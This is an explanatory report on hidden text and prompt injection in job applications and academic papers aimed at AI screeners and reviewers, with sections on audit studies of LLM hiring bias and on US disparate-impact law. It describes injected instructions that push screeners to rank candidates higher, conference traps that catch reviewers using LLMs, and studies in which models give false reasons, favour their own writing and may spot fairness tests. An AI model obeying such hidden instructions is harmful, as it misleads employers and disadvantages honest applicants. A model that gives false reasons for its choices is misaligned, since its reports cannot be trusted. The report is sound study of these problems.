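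Recruiters tend to discuss hidden text as a matter of trust. Natalie Park, the North Carolina recruiter who finds it almost every week, rejects the candidates responsible. "I want candidates who are presenting themselves honestly," she said, according to The Star. People Matters reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. That job involves making other people follow rules, so a willingness to trick the employer is plainly relevant. For other jobs, opinions differ. Louis Taylor, who found Tom Oliver's hidden line, said some managers consider the trick "a stroke of genius" and others consider it deceitful.

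None of these recruiters offers evidence that people who hide text behave worse once they are hired. Carl's lie is a good reason to distrust him, but it would be just as good a reason if he had written it in visible text. Ana's command suggests that she will cheat when it looks easy, although some people who copy such a line from TikTok may think they are following ordinary job-search advice. Ben has given an employer very little reason to distrust him.

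### What applicants say in their defence

Applicants often point out that employers automated first. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added an instruction to his resume and received five interview invitations within days of uploading it to the job board Indeed. At least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me," he said of recruitment agencies' use of AI. There is a double standard in how employers treat AI. Fortune (2025) reported that about 80% of hiring managers dislike AI-generated CVs and cover letters, while many use AI themselves to assess candidates. It also reported that the AI company Anthropic wanted to assess applicants' communication skills without AI assistance.

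But Razak's argument for using AI doesn't support hiding text from the recruiter, since he could have asked a chatbot to improve the visible resume instead. He also treats hiring as a contest between the applicant and the employer, when the person most likely to lose is another applicant who didn't automate anything.

Applicants have a better complaint about secrecy, because a filter may drop them for lacking a phrase and usually nobody tells them. Deepali Vyas, a recruiter who doesn't blame candidates for hiding text, writes that hiring systems "reward people who know how to talk to machines", in a column excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026). A commenter on Schneier's post gave the example of an advert that demands five years' experience with a two-year-old technology. Nobody can honestly pass that filter, but a hidden phrase might at least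 get a person to look at the résumé.

This is probably the best excuse for hidden keywords, but it excuses Ben less than it seems to, because he could list his tools in small but readable type and get the same credit from the software. It doesn't excuse Ana, because her command would put her ahead of people whom the filter had treated just as badly.

The last defence is that the hidden text may be true. Most of the hidden text in the hireEZ resumes listed qualifications, but nobody knows how many of those lists were like Ben's rather than Carl's. Zhang and colleagues describe one category as "fabricated work history", but Kingery reports that the project was not meant to verify the resumes' contents.

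### How conferences ruled on hidden prompts in papers

Academics had much the same argument in 2025. That July, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to be positive. Lin found 18 such papers on one preprint site and none on four others. Some conferences had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs for reviews, so the instructions there could work only if a reviewer broke that rule.

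One author, who had already lost a paper to what looked like an AI-written review, used this to defend hidden prompts. Speaking anonymously in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the author compares a hidden prompt to hot sauce you put in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, since neither has any effect unless someone breaks the rules.

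Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. All 18 papers asked for favourable treatment instead. Lin also objects that an author can keep the good review if the prompt works and call the prompt a test if somebody finds it. The author with the hot sauce conceded that a neutral prompt would have been better in hindsight, partly because it might not have led to rejection.

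The machine-learning conference ICML rejected the hot-sauce defence too. Its *Publication Ethics* classes a hidden prompt that seeks a favourable review as scientific misconduct and compares it to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats the prompt as attempted collusion. If the prompt produces a positive review, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer accountable.

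Job applicants are in a weaker position than the author with the hot sauce, because employers that screen with AI generally aren't breaking a rule that applicants could claim to enforce. The bribery comparison therefore fits Ana well, but it fits Ben badly because he gives the screener only evidence. ICLR's approach would also stop an employer from putting all the blame on Ana, because the employer chose to rely on the screener's verdict.

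The conferences' penalties have varied more than their views of the practice. In 2025, ICML found a handful of hidden prompts in papers it had already accepted. It contacted the authors and reported them to its board but let the papers stand, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably made travel plans. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now allows the conference to reject every paper by an author involved in prompt injection, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". The author with the hot sauce hadn't consulted any co-authors before adding the prompt, so under a rule like that, the co-authors could have had their other papers rejected too.

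### Hidden instructions as traps

ICML has also used hidden instructions itself, in the neutral way that Lin describes. In 2026 some of its reviewers worked under a rule against using LLMs, which they had either chosen or said they would accept. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers checked. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. A program picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives

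170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion possible pairs

so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person still checked every flag. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for the submission had broken the rule.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This supports the suspicion that a model can resist plainly harmful instructions but still follow one that looks harmless, such as a request for a higher rating.

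NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026 and drew more criticism. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews.

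Some employers set traps for applicants in the same way. Slashdot's *Weed Out ChatGPT-Written Job Applications By Hiding a Prompt Just For AI* relayed a Business Insider story about this. In one version, the advert contains a hidden request for a poem about frogs, and an applicant who pastes the whole advert into a chatbot may send back the poem. An article on DEV Community points out that the trap doesn't catch applicants who read the advert, work out the requirements and then ask a chatbot for help.

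Employers have some reason to be suspicious of applicants. The Markup (2026), a news organisation, described the applications it received for an engineering job. Many answers to one question followed the same four-sentence pattern, and a few included the words "ChatGPT says". In several resumes, the work experience didn't suit the employer named but matched The Markup's own job description almost perfectly.

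Still, the frog poem is harder to defend than ICML's phrases. ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use an LLM, whereas an applicant who has seen no rule against AI hasn't broken one. The trap can also catch someone who didn't use AI. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people, generally ignore text colour, so a blind applicant might hear the request and write the poem because the employer seemed to want it.

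People who receive recruiters' messages have set traps as well. According to NDTV, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, received the flan recipe after putting a request for one in his LinkedIn profile. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a software developer who got recruiting bots to write in Old English and address the developer as "My Lord". These requests pass Lin's test because they show that a machine wrote the message and don't improve anyone's chances of getting a job.

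### Hidden text the applicant didn't add

Auer's experience at NeurIPS shows how easily a careful reader can blame the wrong person. He found a hidden prompt in a paper after converting it from PDF to Word, and he rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors had put the prompt there. In fact, the conference organisers had added it after the paper was submitted. Auer withdrew the flag only after he found a hidden prompt in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit.

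Hidden text in a resume may not come from the applicant. The hireEZ reviewers found leftovers from templates and file converters, and scanning software often puts an invisible copy of the words behind the picture of a page so that people can search it. Applicants may also add image descriptions for screen readers, which some extraction programs pick up although they never appear on the page. But an employer can't ignore everything attached to an image. The Star reports that one candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot.

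The content of hidden text is often better evidence of intent than the fact that it is hidden. A fragment of a software company's name is almost certainly an accident. A list of common office skills could have come with a template. Sentences copied from the employer's own advert could hardly have come with one, so somebody must have added them for this application. Whoever wrote a command like Ana's clearly meant to influence a screener, but that may have been the template's maker rather than the applicant.

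If several resumes contain the same hidden text, the applicants may have used the same template or watched the same video, so the match doesn't settle the question. Many of the hidden prompts in academic papers had identical wording, apparently because researchers were sharing them.

### What to do with a flag

Automatic rejection is the cheapest response for the employer, at least at first, but it does the most harm to innocent applicants. About one in seven of the cascade detector's flags was wrong in the hireEZ comparison, so a flag is far weaker evidence than ICML had when it rejected papers. An applicant with a faulty template would also be rejected by every employer with the same rule, and might never learn why. Barach adds that these mistakes are unlikely to affect applicants equally, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant can get. The employer loses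 some good candidates, including Ben, and the rule deters nobody unless applicants know about it.

Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) mentions silent removal of hidden text in its careers advice. This option treats everyone alike. Ana, Ben and Carl would compete on their visible text, and no one would have to judge their motives. But the employer may hire Ana or Carl without knowing what they tried, which would matter a good deal to Paul Lee. Applicants also risk nothing by trying. Barach's software instead leaves a marker where it deletes a command-like phrase, so a person can later see that something was there.

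Barach recommends sending flags to a person, with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting the applicant. A reviewer can dismiss a watermark in seconds, but harder cases take longer. If flags took an average of five minutes each, reviewing the roughly 1,280 in a pool of 100,000 would take about 107 hours. If reviewers are as divided as the managers Taylor describes, two applicants with the same hidden line could get opposite results at the same company. A written rule would at least make the company's decisions consistent.

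The fairest way to treat an innocent applicant is to tell them about the problem and let them explain it. Taylor did this informally when he phoned Oliver. NeurIPS (2026) does it formally, letting people it accuses of collusion respond before the organisers make a final decision. An innocent applicant may find the call embarrassing, but also learns that the template needs replacing. Anyone can blame a template, which makes this harder for the employer, but some of these excuses are easy to check. An applicant can send the template, and a short test would show whether Ben knows his tools.

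An employer doesn't have to call everyone. It could remove the hidden text, score what is left, and look into a flag only when the applicant still makes the shortlist. If flagged applicants were as likely as others to get that far, a shortlist of 30 would contain

30 × 0.0128 ≈ 0.4 flagged applicants

on average, or about two for every five vacancies. A recruiter can make that many phone calls. Applicants who miss the shortlist would lose nothing because of the flag, since the employer would have rejected them on their visible resumes anyway.

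ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS have published rules that authors can read before they submit. But Park and Taylor describe their own practices, and an applicant can't know which of them will open the file. Employers could address part of the problem by saying in the job advert that they score only text a person can see. Ben would then have good reason to put his list in visible text.

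## What do hiring audit studies say about the fairness of screening?

People who object that hidden text takes places from better applicants assume that the screener would otherwise have ranked those applicants first. Researchers have tested this assumption on human recruiters for decades and on language models in the last few years.

An audit study is an experiment that sends or scores matched applications differing in one feature, such as the name. If the applications are otherwise identical, and there are enough of them, the name must explain any difference in the results. The injection experiments use the same logic. Baxi and colleagues ranked a resume with and without an added line, just as an auditor compares a resume's results under two names.

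### The same resume under two names

In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented resumes, randomly giving each a White-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a White-sounding name had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15.

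A stronger resume also raised callbacks more for White names than for Black ones. If a screener behaved like those employers, an extra skill on a resume, hidden or visible, would help a Black applicant less than a White one.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. A distinctively Black name made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact the applicant. This gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the companies would fall between 0.2 and 4.0 points.

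Kline and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women overall, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. Pooling many employers, or many models, in one audit can therefore hide bias when several of them are biased in opposite directions.

The experiments measured each employer's whole process, so these figures may not reflect only human decisions, though people often treat them as the human baseline for AI screening. By 2022, large employers commonly filtered applications with tracking systems, which may have rejected some of the applications in the later study. Neither study shows who would have been hired, because the applicants were invented and couldn't be interviewed.

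### From favouring White names to favouring Black ones

An early large audit of language models, by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in 2024, found a strong preference for White names. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analysed the data, reports that three models each scored 39,814 combinations of a job description and a set of 80 equally qualified candidates, producing more than nine million scores. The main result, as reported in *BiasLab* (2026), was that the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. The 85% measures how often White names scored higher, not how large the difference was.

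An and colleagues reported a different pattern in 2025. According to Roy and colleagues' summary of the experiment, several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave 14 models real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked for a one-word answer on whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. Every model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a White-associated or Black-associated name. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer cancel out. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, then

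gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ number of pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, that is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues note that this is larger than a 1.6-point gap from the Kline experiment, a figure that holds employer and occupation constant. Against the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues give as their main result, the model did about as badly as the employers.

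None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias overshot and then improved, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 to compare with the newer ones.

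Names can also change many individual decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. A gap of 3.0 points implies that only the Black-named candidate got a yes in about 2,180 of those pairs and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460. Some of these differences may come from particular names rather than race, but the name would still decide who got the callback.

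### Audits that find little or nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared results for White names with those for Black, Hispanic and Asian names. None of the 36 main comparisons they planned in advance remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

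In hiring, the models rated Black-named candidates 0.047 higher than White-named candidates on a scale of 1 to 5. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check whether their test could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in some of the triage rankings. They reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest. Their result therefore rules out a large name effect in these models, but not a slight one.

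Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. They found no significant differences between groups for MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B, but found 29 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. For one orthopaedic surgeon's resume, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. In the main text, they report "little or no bias" in any of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 differences in the appendix.

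Whether seven points would matter depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 56 best matched Nemotron's own shortlisting decisions, and both groups would pass it. An employer that interviewed only candidates scoring 80 or more would treat the two groups very differently.

The same researchers compared surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups protected by India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but individual scores could differ widely. GPT-OSS gave one weakened resume 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers selected such examples afterwards, and others went the other way, so the gaps suggest unstable scoring more than consistent prejudice.

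### Why the audits disagree

The most obvious reason the results differ is that the studies tested different models. Wilson and Caliskan used models that convert a job description and a resume into lists of numbers and rank resumes by how close the two lists are. Gao and colleagues used chat models. Developers train chat models to answer sensitive questions carefully, which may be why the newer ones behave so differently. Even among the newer ones, though, the results range from no gap to a gap of three points.

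An audit's result can also depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from resumes for 14 jobs, which ought to worsen any assessment. Nemotron's average score out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but its decisions to shortlist or reject changed for only two. A yes-or-no audit of that model would find little effect of names because its decisions rarely change, even when required qualifications are missing. An employer that uses only the yes-or-no answer would see the same thing, so the audit isn't necessarily flawed, but a result for one form of answer can't show that another is fair.

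Studies differ in whether they let a model rate two candidates as equal or make it choose one. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested both approaches with pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

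Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one resume under four names, then asked what the request had been for. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without prompting. They may have ranked the names equally because they recognised the test, but the ties don't prove this, since the models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing in resumes of varying quality, only 2% of answers mentioned fairness or bias, and the researchers still found no significant name effect.

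The order of the resumes may matter more than the names on them. In Roy and colleagues' tests, all four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models favored the first of four candidates, moving that candidate up by 0.11 places on average. This effect was at least comparable in size to any name effect they measured. An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first or the last resume has the advantage, but it can score each resume separately or compare them in several orders. An auditor who doesn't balance the order may mistake its effect for a name effect.

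Even careful auditors can make this kind of mistake. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the instructions appeared to turn a small advantage for Black names into a disadvantage, but the Black and White names in that subset were on different applications. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the apparent shift fell from 0.32 rating points to 0.01.

All these name tests also leave something out. They hold qualifications constant, so they can't measure a gap that arises because groups differ, on average, in education or experience. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,800 resumes from American population statistics to separate the two routes:

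total indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

American discrimination law may allow an employer to justify the first part but not the second. Yu and colleagues report that the overall gap can hide this difference, since a model may be biased through only one route, or in opposite directions through the two. Treating years of experience as a legitimate qualification is itself a choice, because past discrimination can affect who gets experience.

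### Can the screener pick the better candidate?

A screener can treat every group alike and still fail to pick the more qualified candidate. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of resumes in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three additional relevant qualifications. They used Claude and Gemini models to write the resumes, starting from 186 real job advertisements. Ranges in the table cover the results for the two sets of resumes. Guessing would be right half the time.

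| Model | Correct when one qualification differs | Correct when three differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The low figures are less serious than they look because, for most models, the errors were refusals to choose, and an employer could send those cases to a person. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its errors. The models' explanations were also sometimes false. A model might acknowledge that two candidates were equally qualified, then prefer one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

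The test is easier than real screening, where one applicant rarely has all of another's qualifications and more. With real resumes posted on Reddit, the models' accuracy fell by about nine points on average. The injection experiments also used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, so some of the rankings that hidden text disturbed were probably not very good to begin with. Manipulation can do more harm to rankings from the stronger models in the table, since those models usually rank the better candidate first without it.

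### An advantage for text written by a model

Applicants can gain an advantage without hiding anything. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models then compared versions of the same resume, most chose their own over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

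Xu and colleagues put models' bias toward their own resumes at 67% to 82%. That figure seems to be a margin, since the paper also says that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own resumes to GPT-4o's by 28%, though later work describes it as the share of the time a model chose its own version. The simulated hiring results are easier to interpret. Across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written resumes. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a resume, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

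That comparison matters less if nearly everyone uses AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of them score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators had only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above the average and those by the least favoured scored 0.53 below it. When the evaluators also had the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones when judged on their CVs alone.

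A candidate's record counted far more than the choice of chatbot, but small differences matter near a cut-off. In the worst pairing of models, about two of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of which chatbot had written their letter.

The least favoured text came from two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues treat these models as the choice of applicants who can't afford a subscription. These applicants are probably more likely to use the free version of a commercial chatbot, so the disadvantage may affect fewer people than this suggests.

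Self-preference also complicates the moral case against hidden text. An applicant who pays for the right chatbot can move past someone more qualified, and no employer would reject the resume as cheating. Unlike hidden text, however, the chatbot's writing is visible to the recruiter.

### The same competence in a different form

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how LLM screening responds when a resume's writing changes but its facts stay the same. They created 102 fictitious candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each resume: a plain bulleted list, a wordier version, one written in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI, and one slightly scrambled, as if text extraction had gone wrong. A program checked that no version added a skill or lost a fact.

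Six small open models scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores to see which of two candidates scored higher. Changing the presentation changed the result in 29% to 46% of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the six at identifying stronger candidates, the result still changed in 30% of comparisons.

Some changes corrected an earlier error, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead also counts as a change. In a fifth of the original pairs, the candidates were at the same level, so neither order is clearly wrong. The largest of these models has about eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might be more consistent.

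Still, the result strengthens the suspicion that harmless added text would have produced some of the rises in the injection experiments. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, adding redundant words changed 25% of the comparisons. But Chen and Xiao compared pairs of candidates, so an auditor can't simply subtract this figure from an attack success rate.

Extraction errors were the most disruptive change for Qwen, affecting 47% of comparisons. An honest applicant with an awkward resume template could therefore lose a place even if no one manipulated anything.

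### Recruiters tend to follow the recommendation

Employers often rely on a recruiter to catch the software's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 528 people, who completed 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, they read a job description and five resumes and chose three candidates to interview. The study assigned each person four tasks: one without AI recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, and two with recommendations biased by race, one moderately and one severely.

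Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose candidates from the favoured group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes, and some people followed the recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

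The experiment probably overstates how easily a recruiter would accept a bad candidate. The researchers matched the candidates closely for quality, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a near-tie, and participants had only four minutes for each task. A recruiter might well notice if hidden text promoted someone plainly unqualified. But a small boost most helps applicants close to the cut-off, where recruiters face much the same near-tie.

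Warnings may not help much. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, found that people who looked up little information beyond an AI's ranking made worse selections. Reminding them of their responsibility or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change this. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers behind the 528-person experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason. Recruiters might do better if they had to write down reasons from the original resume before seeing the score, but none of these studies tested that.

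### Who gains from hidden text, and who loses?

Applicants whom a screener underrates because of their names have a real grievance, and hidden text might offset some of their loss. But it works for anyone who knows about the trick and is willing to use it, including weaker candidates, who gained the most on one model.

At current rates, a biased screener could easily do more damage than the applicants who try to trick it. With the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,000 applicants with Black names would get about 21 fewer callbacks than 1,000 with White names. Among any 1,000 applicants, about ten would have hidden text in their resumes. If all ten resumes contained hidden instructions, and these succeeded 8% to 39% of the time, as they did with most models in the laboratory, one to four of those applicants would gain. But most real hidden text contains no instructions.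 With a model that has no name gap, manipulation would be the larger problem.

Hidden text in someone else's resume hurts honest applicants just below the cut-off. Some of them will be there because of their names, their resume templates or the order in which the software read the files, so the hidden text adds to a disadvantage they already have.

No published data show how the use of hidden text varies by race, sex or disability. The hireEZ researchers could compare applicants by education, seniority, industry and region, but they worked with resumes that had the names removed. So nobody knows whether the practice widens or narrows the gaps between groups.

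No published data show how often detectors wrongly flag applicants of different races, sexes or disability statuses. The rates could differ, because accented letters and image descriptions for screen readers could both set off a detector by mistake. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) notes that researchers have found bias against people with disabilities in language models, so a disabled applicant could face both a lower score and a mistaken accusation.

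An audit study could measure how often a detector wrongly flags resumes that contain no manipulation. A researcher would change only the name, the template or the accessibility features of these resumes and count how often the detector flagged each version. An employer could run the same test before letting a flag affect anyone's application.

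## When does a manipulable screener break discrimination law?

A hiring tool can be inaccurate, easy to fool and unfair to good candidates without breaking American discrimination law. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An honest applicant who loses a place to someone who hid text in their application has no claim under Title VII unless the loss is connected to one of those characteristics.

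National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes two theories that plaintiffs have used for more than fifty years. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact is when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, regardless of the employer's intent. If an employer read that hidden text was slightly more common in resumes from Asia and told recruiters to check applicants of Asian origin more strictly, that would be disparate treatment. A screener that follows a hidden command does so no matter who wrote it, so a complaint about the screener itself will usually allege disparate impact.

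### From Griggs to a three-step test

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, against 12% of its Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job and Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

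In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these cases harder to win. It held that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery couldn't rely on the racial make-up of the workforce alone and had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. It also left them with the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing this kind of liability, sets out the test that resulted:

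1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on the group.

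The first step is hard for an applicant rejected by an online system, who may not know whether a kill question, a keyword filter, a language model or a recruiter was responsible. The statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. An employer can't defend the screener by pointing out that the people it finally hired were a balanced group, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

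### What the four-fifths rule measures

Someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a disparate impact. The usual starting point is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares selection rates:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is an enforcement guideline and doesn't appear in Title VII, so a court can find adverse impact above 0.8 or decline to find it below 0.8.

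The ratio of two groups' selection rates depends heavily on how selective the employer is. The racial gap in callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit was only 3.2 percentage points, but callbacks were so rare that the ratio was about 0.67. If a screener passed 50% of one group and 46.8% of another, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.94.

In small pools, chance alone can also make a fair process fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose two groups of 200 people compete for 100 places and the employer draws names at random. Each group gets 50 places on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A split of 56 to 44 gives a ratio of 0.79, which fails the rule, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens about one time in five.

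In very large pools, by contrast, even a ratio of 0.97 can be very unlikely to arise by chance. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Courts often ask whether the result is more than two or three standard deviations from the result expected by chance.

### If one group hides text more than another

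No court or agency appears to have ruled on whether hidden text can produce an unlawful disparate impact. A plaintiff could make at least three arguments that it does. The simplest is that members of one group use hidden text more often and the screener rewards them for it.

Take the same two groups of 200, all equally qualified, and assume that everyone who hides an instruction gets a place. If 10% of group A and 2% of group B do so, they take 24 of the 100 places. The other 376 people compete for the 76 that remain, so each has about a 20.2% chance:

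group A: (20 + 180 × 0.202) ÷ 200 ≈ 28.2%

group B: (4 + 196 × 0.202) ÷ 200 ≈ 21.8%

impact ratio: 21.8 ÷ 28.2 ≈ 0.77

That is below four-fifths, although no one considered which group anybody belonged to. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Share hiding instructions, A and B | Places | How often the instruction works | Selection rates, A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
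| 10% and 2% | 100 | Always | 28.2% and 21.8% | 0.77 |
| 10% and 2% | 100 | 39% of the time | 26.2% and 23.8% | 0.91 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 100 | Always | 25.4% and 24.6% | 0.97 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 10 | Always | 3.0% and 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 10 | 39% of the time | 2.7% and 2.3% | 0.86 |

The 39% is the highest success rate for ordinary instructions in the LinkedIn-profile experiment, excluding the two GPT-5 models at minimal reasoning. Using it makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a better verdict doesn't guarantee an applicant a place.

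When hidden text is about as common as it is in real resumes, the ratio stays near 1 if the employer selects a quarter of applicants. It can fall to 0.67 if the employer selects one in 40, because four applicants with hidden instructions can then fill four of the ten places. Employers with very many applicants for each job are therefore the most exposed to this argument, and they are also the most likely to screen by machine.

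A disparity would still be hard to prove statistically in a pool this small. The first row of the table is a split of about 56 to 44, which a fair lottery would often produce. With ten times as many applicants and places, the same percentages would be more than four standard deviations from an even split. The 0.97 in the third row would exceed two standard deviations only with about 26,000 applicants in each group.

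The larger obstacle is the lack of data on hidden text by race or sex. The closest data are the hireEZ study's regional rates, which include 1.29% for Asia and 1.01% for North America. If two equal groups used hidden text at those rates, there were places for a quarter of the applicants, and hidden text always worked, the ratio of the groups' selection rates would be 0.99. Where an applicant lives also isn't the same as national origin.

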